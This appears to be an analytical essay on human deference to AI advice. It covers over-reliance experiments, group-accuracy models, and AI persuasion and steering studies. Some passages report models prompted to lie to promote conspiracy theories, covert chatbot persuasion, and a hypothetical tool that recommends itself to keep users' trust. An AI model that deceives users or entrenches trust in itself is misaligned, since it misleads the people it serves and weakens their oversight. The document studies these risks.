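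When teams were wrong and the AI was right, they failed to switch to its answer 3.9% of the time. When teams started out right, they switched to a wrong answer from the AI 1.7% of the time. Both errors were rare, but these teams deferred too little slightly more often than too much.

The 1.7% from the quiz isn't comparable with the 79.8% from the puzzles, because the 79.8% includes people who would have been wrong anyway. In the puzzle experiment, wrong advice reduced the share of right answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, so people lost about 31% of the right answers they would have given. The 1.7% covers all the questions that teams first got right, including those where the AI was also right. When both AI teammates agreed on the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time. The quiz players still did better, but by less than comparing 1.7% with 79.8% would suggest.

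It probably helped that the players knew their subject, could talk to each other, saw over many rounds which AI systems did well, and had two systems whose disagreements could alert them to possible errors. When the two systems disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% of the time later. The share of their final answers that were wrong fell from 28% to 18%.

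Some of the cues teams used were poor. When they chose an answer by the systems' confidence scores, they were right only 52% of the time. Agreement could also mislead them. When one AI repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

Another part of the game tested delegation. The AI teammates could answer without anyone seeing the answer first, unless the team muted them for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it on. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost points.

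### Whether people with AI beat either alone

In the quiz, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% someone would have reached by always picking the better of the two AI answers in hindsight.

The tournament's design made this result more likely, because the organisers wanted people and AI to get different questions wrong. The AI systems also ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind today's best. As AI improves, people have fewer of its mistakes to correct and more right answers that they might change to wrong ones.

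In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who were paid for right answers and got feedback after each answer rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they saw and 7.8% of the right advice. These rates give a rough idea of where the balance lies if we assume that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, which is generous, and that the person always asks the AI.

| AI is right | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Person with AI |
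|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.5 points | 12.7 points | 77.2% |
| 80% | 6.2 points | 8.5 points | 82.2% |
| 90% | 7.0 points | 4.2 points | 87.2% |
| 95% | 7.4 points | 2.1 points | 89.7% |

These people would improve on an AI that is right less than about 84% of the time, but would make the results of a more accurate one worse. Without the money and feedback, people rejected 20.0% of wrong advice and 12.4% of right advice, so the threshold falls to about 62%. Whether the same person's corrections help or harm can therefore depend on how accurate the AI is, and the hurricane forecasters described earlier may be an example.

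But the break-even point depends on the kind of question. A person who knows something the AI doesn't, like the dermatologist who knew the mole had started to bleed, can reject the advice much more selectively than someone solving a puzzle.

### Which remedies work

Quick feedback is the best-tested remedy. It has larger effects than paying people to be accurate, although the studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

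| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback (Jones and colleagues, experiment 3) | Followed an adviser that had always been wrong | 48% | 21% |
| Feedback and pay (Shaw and Nave, experiment 3) | Rejected wrong advice | 20% | 42% |
| Pay and reminders (Marcoccia and colleagues, experiment 3) | Right answers when the AI was usually wrong | 11% | 16% |

Feedback can make people less likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback and pay together raised the share of right advice that people followed from 88% to 92%. They also reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed, though it stayed above half. Part of the benefit came from people trying harder, since their accuracy on puzzles without AI rose from 42% to 64%.

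Paying people without giving them feedback made them consult the AI less often and answer a little more accurately, but they couldn't learn from the pay that the AI was bad at this kind of question. In the third film experiment, paying people who had AI raised their rate of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people who had the same incentive and no AI.

Outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late or never. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice won't find out how a different career would have gone. People can get some feedback by occasionally checking one of the AI's past answers against another source. It is better to choose the answer at random, because checking only those that look odd would miss the plausible mistakes. None of these studies tested this habit.

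A simpler remedy is to answer before seeing the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and other designs that make people think first, such as making them wait for the AI's answer. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Deciding first also gives a person an opinion the AI hasn't influenced, which can count as separate evidence.

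Answering before seeing the advice isn't enough by itself. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered first, and many still let a bad adviser talk them out of a right answer. Answering first could also lead people to give good advice even less weight, since people in judge-advisor experiments tend to stay too close to their first estimate. It is probably most useful when the person knows something about the subject and then compares the reasons for the two answers.

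The evidence for verification tools is weaker. Everyone in the medical experiment described earlier had links and web search, so it can't show how much those tools helped. In the quiz, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question, but those explanations weren't randomly assigned. Players were also drawn to explanations with quotations, though quotations were a poorer guide to whether the AI was right than how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. A link is useful if the user opens it and finds the claim there, but it can do harm if it only makes the answer look better supported.

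Users can also test a chatbot on questions they can already answer. In the experiments without feedback, people noticed some of the adviser's false claims but didn't hold them against it later, which suggests that users should write down the score instead of relying on a general impression. The answers should also come from a reliable record. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and anyone who had marked the adviser against those wrong answers would have penalised it for being right.

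Twenty questions are enough to identify a poor source. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time has a 92% chance of getting at least 18 right, while one that is right 70% of the time has less than a 4% chance. Twenty questions can't reliably distinguish 95% accuracy from 90%, because a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would still get at least 18 right about two times in three.

The main weakness of this test is that the questions people can already answer are often ones that many others have written about, so a chatbot is more likely to get them right than the questions people need help with. A user who tested one of the three newer chatbots on famous scenes from well-known films might see a perfect score, and then trust its answer about which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a question all three got wrong.

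## The risk of many people deferring to a few AI systems

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each would be right 70% of the time without help, their mistakes are independent, and an AI system would be right 90% of the time. Anyone who copies the AI is more likely to be right. But if everyone copies it, the majority will be right only 90% of the time, while a majority of 101 independent voters would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Accuracy falls well before everyone copies. The majority is right about 99% of the time if 20 people copy the AI, 94% if 30 do, and 90% if 50 do.

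Real people share many mistakes, so a real group would lose less accuracy by copying the AI than this one. The problem also depends on the group making one decision together. If the 101 people were each deciding whether to take a particular drug, copying the AI would cut the average number of wrong decisions from about 30 to about 10, though whenever the AI was wrong, everyone would be wrong at the same time.

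### Huang's simulation

Huang tested whether a group does better by listening only to members who have proved accurate. In the simulation, scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads, considering six possibilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates by Bayes' rule, with random errors that are larger for some scientists than for others. Everyone can see everyone else's record, which is the average Brier score of their predictions of earlier tosses.

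Each scientist then mixes their own conclusion with the average opinion of the top scorers. Some rely almost entirely on their own tosses and others almost entirely on their peers. Depending on the scientist, the top scorers are anywhere from the top 5% of the community to the top half. Scientists hear each other's conclusions but not the tosses behind them, so they can't tell whether two colleagues have separate evidence or are both repeating a third colleague.

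Huang compared this community with one whose members rank each other by track record but never change their views in response. The scientists who listened were less accurate, averaged over 600 runs of 100 rounds. Their community was also much worse at recognising its experts, because the people consulted most were less likely to be the most accurate.

After only a few tosses, many of the best records come from luck, and everyone moves towards the lucky people's opinions. Later evidence doesn't correct this, because by then opinions are so similar that it is hard to tell from people's records whose is more accurate. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who says 70% has an expected advantage of only 0.0004 Brier points over one who says 72%. By the calculation used earlier to compare forecasters, it would take about 8,400 tosses for that advantage to reach two standard errors.

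Huang tried two fixes. In the more effective one, the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone, and accuracy rose sharply once they began to listen. Their ability to recognise experts jumped to the level of the community that never listened, then weakened as opinions converged. In the other, half the scientists chose whom to consult at random. This also helped, but accuracy rose much less because those scientists sometimes adopted the opinions of people with poor records.

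Both fixes are hard to carry out. Data can be expensive, and a scientist who ignores well-known early results may struggle to publish. Listening to others at random helps the community, but each scientist does better by consulting the top scorers and leaving the random listening to someone else.

Huang contrasts her result with a more hopeful one from a model by Bruner and Holman. Their agents learn the truth after every round, and become slightly more likely to consult the same agents again if their own estimate was accurate. These preferences build slowly, so the agents consult almost at random for a long time. They see results only for those they consulted, and can learn how many others to consult. In the end, the most reliable agents gather evidence and the unreliable ones listen to them. Records therefore seem to help when people act on them slowly and regularly find out the truth.

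Huang's scientists also naively treat a record of five tosses like a record of fifty. Adjusting short records towards the average would reduce the influence of lucky beginners. People choosing an AI system can make the same mistake if they all switch to whichever bot won the last fifty-question tournament. Early luck is easier to rule out for AI systems than for scientists, because developers can test the systems on thousands of questions. But the other half of Huang's explanation still applies, because nobody can tell from the scores who is best if everyone submits nearly the same forecast.

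### One AI system or many

In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) identify three main ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: persuasion, people handing mental work to AI, and feedback loops. They expect these to reinforce one another. All three matter more if most people use the same few systems.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Using several chatbots protects them less than it seems to, because different companies' models often choose the same wrong answer.

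A mathematical model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, shows how one shared system could distort what a population believes. Each person starts with one piece of evidence of equal quality. People then repeatedly average their opinion with those of the people they listen to, and with the output of an AI system that learns from everyone's opinions:

New opinion = (1 − β) × average opinion of the people listened to + β × AI's output

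New AI output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of everyone's opinions

Here β is how much people rely on the AI, and a low ρ means the AI updates quickly. Everyone eventually reaches the same opinion. Ideally, that opinion would be the plain average of all the original evidence, and its distance from that average measures how badly the population has learned.

Suppose 80 of 100 people belong to a majority group, and everyone gives each member of their own group four times as much attention as each member of the other. The majority's evidence should have 80% of the influence on the final opinion. Without AI it has 89%, because majority members hear mostly from each other. With an AI whose β and ρ are both one half, the majority's influence falls to 83% if the training text reflects the population, but rises to 93% if the majority wrote 95% of that text.

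The developer could compensate by cutting the majority's share of the training text to 70%, which would lower the majority's influence to 77%. But if the developer had misjudged the population and the two groups listened to each other freely, people would have reached the ideal 80% on their own, and the same correction would lower the majority's influence to 75%.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. If the AI updates too quickly, no range of training weights makes it better than having no AI for every population it might plausibly face. If it updates slowly enough, such a range exists. A fast system mostly learns opinions it has already shaped, so it keeps less of the original evidence than a slow one.

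They also study smaller systems that each learn from people who know about one topic, much as a local newspaper does. These systems improve learning in every population studied, even when they update quickly. Replacing them with a single global system makes people less accurate about at least one topic.

The people in this model never consider whether the AI is repeating their own opinions back to them. Those opinions are also the AI's only information, whereas a real chatbot can open a court record or run a calculation. The model therefore applies better to questions such as whether a neighbourhood is safe than to questions whose answers an AI can check.

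### Feedback between people and models

Developers train models on text and ratings from people who have already talked to earlier models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) work out when this loop could trap a population in a false belief. People in their model keep gathering evidence of their own. Each person treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although the AI has already learned from that person, so everyone's evidence gets counted again on every pass. The population fails to reach the truth if:

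number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 0.1 means treating an opinion as a tenth as precise as its holder claims. With 100 users, the condition holds if both kinds of trust are even slightly above 0.1. Below the threshold, the private evidence leads everyone to the truth.

With millions of users, the condition is very hard to avoid unless people and AI systems give less weight to each opinion as the number of opinions grows. If the AI halves its trust in each user whenever the number of users doubles, the product stays the same. Qiu and colleagues also name factors that work against the risk, including fact-checking and abilities that models learn from sources other than human opinion.

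In one simulation, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people consulting an authority that secretly formed its views from theirs. Their opinions on how history will judge the late US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two opposed clusters and ended in one tight group after 200 rounds. Language models may be more agreeable than people, so the simulation shows that this feedback loop can draw opinions together, but not how strong the effect is among humans.

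Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with ChatGPT and found that the range of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out, and stayed lower. In some cases it grew over time instead, perhaps because people found more uses for the chatbot. A narrower range of topics also doesn't necessarily mean less accuracy, since people may only have learned which questions are worth asking. Spiro's test on Metaculus forecasters, described earlier, found no significant pull towards AI opinions.

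### Loss of independent skill

People who stop practising a skill may lose the ability to notice when an AI gets something wrong. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of randomised trials in which, after using AI, people gave up sooner and performed worse without it. Earlier evidence had come mostly from surveys and interviews, which can't show whether AI weakens people's skills or people with weaker skills use more AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) also raises a concern about curiosity, because an AI agent that solves problems before its user notices them takes away practice at finding questions.

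People can also learn from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that board-game players improved after exposure to programs that could beat them. In their own experiments, elite debaters who spent eight hours studying the AI that had out-argued them then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, though they did not become significantly more persuasive.

One person's loss of skill can also affect others. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which people who work things out for themselves also add to the general knowledge everyone draws on. Good personal advice from AI gives them less reason to make the effort. If the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough in response, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though each person still receives high-quality advice. People in the model can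 therefore be better off with a moderately accurate AI than with a very accurate one.

The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, uses it to support a drastic policy in which governments would suspend AI agents until general knowledge had recovered, then permanently cap the agents' accuracy. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the paper's model has identical generations that never overlap and leaves out differences in what people want. Real societies have older people who pass on what they know, and some people who would study a subject even if a machine could answer every question about it. Robbins argues that including the older generation would change the paper's main results.

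A cap on accuracy would certainly make people's decisions worse now, to prevent a collapse that nobody has observed. There is a stronger case for helping people share the knowledge they produce, because in the model this always makes society better off and more resistant to collapse.

### Steering by developers and governments

A company or government that controls a popular chatbot can change what the chatbot tells millions of people at once. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Two months later, users found that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed the system prompt again.

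Governments have also tried to control what AI systems say. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and in early 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square with users around the world. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". Such a rule could reduce bias or introduce it, depending on who decides what is neutral.

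In 2026, American election campaigns used chatbots to text voters. The campaigns supply the material the chatbots draw on, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Most states don't require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI. Companies can also use chatbots to steer people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) warn that companies have a growing incentive to build advertising into chatbots' advice.

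Users noticed the change to Grok because it was clumsy. A slant on a single subject could be much harder to see, and it may influence people even when they know about it. The Ukrainian news agency UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from a slanted AI. Their views moved towards the AI's slant, whether left or right, and warnings before or after the task made no difference.

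*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found more resistance. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which changed fewer minds when people had heard it described as politically biased. Perhaps people guard against a chatbot that argues with them but not against one that helps them write. A politician who calls a chatbot biased can protect people from manipulation, but can also stop them learning something true, since ChatGPT was correcting a mistake in this study.

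### How far AI can change people's minds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on political views, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much each group of persuaders shifted these ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

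| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

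The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. LSE's *chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that, in a larger set of experiments, chatbots tended to be less accurate when they packed more information into their arguments.

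Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

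These participants knew that someone was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on one economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

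The one-point result is the best evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change its users' politics. But it covers one policy, which may have come up only occasionally, whereas a developer could slant answers on many subjects for years. The 21-point effect came from a conversation at the end of the experiment. If it faded as fast as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, only about 3 points would be left within a year.

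Attempts to persuade voters with AI have had little visible success. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that experiments make persuasion easy because participants have agreed to pay attention. One firm told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations. Even if each conversation had moved a voter by 13 points, the average effect per text would have been about 0.15 points.

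Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 midterms. Tadepalli notes that Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily, while Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, since many things affect an election and a fake video is very different from a conversation. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* quotes experts cautioning that some covert campaigns may not have been discovered yet.

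Tadepalli's argument applies to strangers trying to get someone's attention, but a chatbot already has the user's attention because the user asked it a question. That makes Kalla's experiment more relevant to deference than the election results are.

AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. In one condition of *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave facts and counterarguments but wasn't instructed to persuade lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect. An AI that had to avoid evidence was much less effective.

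But facts, or things that look like facts, can either correct false beliefs or strengthen them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, gave models permission to lie and had them argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. So the developer's choices matter more here than the audience's ability to spot a lie.

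### The case for deferring anyway

If an AI system is more accurate than the people who consult it, they will make more mistakes on average by refusing to follow it. In the opening example, people who keep their own opinion are wrong three times as often as people who copy the AI. Shared mistakes can do more harm than scattered ones, as when every bank misjudges the same loans. But deference there would make the group worse off only if each mistake copied from the AI did more than three times as much harm as a scattered one. For most private decisions, such as how to fill in a tax form, it matters little to one person whether a stranger made the same error.

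People also tend to underuse good advice, as several of the experiments described earlier found. Scott Alexander complains that people have a genius in their pocket and would rather repeat conspiracy theories than ask it. Warnings about over-reliance could make this worse, especially among people who already distrust experts.

People who don't use AI rarely form their views independently either. They may ask a friend who saw the same video, or rely on a partisan newspaper. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about political persuasion, much of which is already selective or misleading. AI should therefore be judged on whether it is more accurate than the source it replaces.

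The case for deferring to AI systems is strong when they have good records on the question and people can discover their mistakes. It is weaker when a mistake would be irreversible, or when nobody would still have the skill or evidence to notice it. It also assumes that the AI systems will stay accurate, but a company can change a model overnight.

### Forecasting as a licence for opinions

Most chatbots avoid taking sides on controversial questions. Alexander thinks this can't last as people hand more of their thinking to AI. He fears that developers, regulators or whoever can organise a boycott will then decide the chatbots' opinions. He would prefer those opinions to come from whichever method makes the best forecasts.

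He wants an AI to describe what the country might look like under each candidate, including the chance of a recession, and let the user decide which outcome is better, rather than tell people how to vote. Someone who asked whether to marry their partner might hear that the couple had an 85% chance of divorcing within five years. This separates facts from values more clearly than a recommendation does, but someone still has to choose which consequences to forecast. An AI that always mentioned recessions and never mentioned prisons would steer people even if its numbers were accurate.

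Alexander expects AI forecasters to disagree sometimes, because of biased training text, a biased company or government pressure. Prediction markets would then provide a check, because biased systems would lose money to accurate ones, and people who didn't trust any single AI could use the market price. He also expects AI to improve markets, since hundreds of cheap AI traders could study questions that no professional has time for.

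A market among AI systems would catch a bias that only one of them had, but it would catch a mistake they all shared only if some trader knew better and had enough money to move the price. If most traders were AI systems that relied on the market price as heavily as ForecastBench's baseline models do, the price would mainly reflect itself, as opinions do in Huang's simulation. Like any other kind of scoring, markets also can't settle claims that never resolve.

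### What a society can do

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, worries in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that tools for finding the truth could go wrong in two ways. In "trust lock-in", an early tool gains people's trust without deserving it and then keeps it, perhaps by recommending itself over its rivals. In "epistemic misalignment", a powerful tool leads people away from the truth on subjects where nobody can check the answers. This second risk is lower for forecasting tools, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, and greatest for philosophical and conceptual questions, where developers may end up rewarding answers that are merely satisfying.

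Public scoring is the most direct protection against misplaced trust. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes that independent evaluators publish how many of each AI's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false. They would also check whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, or becomes evasive when a subject affects its developer's interests. Another proposed test measures whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related matters with the AI. This would detect a chatbot that misleads people without saying anything false.

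Huang's results suggest that evaluators should be careful about publishing rankings early. A table based on thirty questions could lead millions of users to choose a system that scored well by luck. Showing margins of error, or waiting for results from several hundred questions, would do less harm. Each subject also needs its own score, since accuracy varies so much by task.

Testing influence on values is harder because there is no right answer to compare with. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with AI systems. Their standard was deliberative polling, in which ordinary citizens study and discuss an issue before giving their views. An AI that moves people in the same direction as a deliberative poll is probably informing them, and one that moves them in the opposite direction deserves investigation. The value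 of the comparison depends on the quality of the poll's briefing materials and the choice of participants.

Audits can find things that scores miss, such as a secret instruction to favour a sponsor. They work only if auditors can see the instructions and the public can trust the auditors. Forethought suggests having several institutions with different political affiliations check the same system, so that most people trust at least one of them. It also suggests laws against paying a developer to make its AI more favourable to the payer. Forethought warns that a law against AI falsehoods could be abused for political ends. That fear is reasonable if the government that enforces the law also appoints the people who decide what is true.

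A variety of AI systems would limit the damage from any one of them, but only if they make different mistakes. They are more likely to do so if they learn from separate evidence, like the local systems in the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues. Variety also means that some people use a worse source, as in Huang's version with random listening. Variety would do the most harm if people chose the chatbot that agreed with them.

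Preserving human expertise may take fewer people than it seems. Suppose the AI in the opening example served millions of users, while 51 people answered a sample of the same questions without it. If each of them was right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would disagree with the AI on more than 99% of the questions it got wrong. Everyone else could keep using the AI until the panel reported a problem. Panel members would have to still practise the skill, have their own evidence and answer before reading the AI's answer. The panel wouldn't help with questions where unaided people do no better than chance, which will include more of the hardest questions as AI improves.

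Forethought notes that the organisations with enough computing power to make the best AI tools often have the strongest commercial or political interests, and suggests that smaller, more independent groups concentrate on evaluating those tools. It also argues that careful developers shouldn't hold back for fear of trust lock-in, because everybody would then come to trust some other tool.
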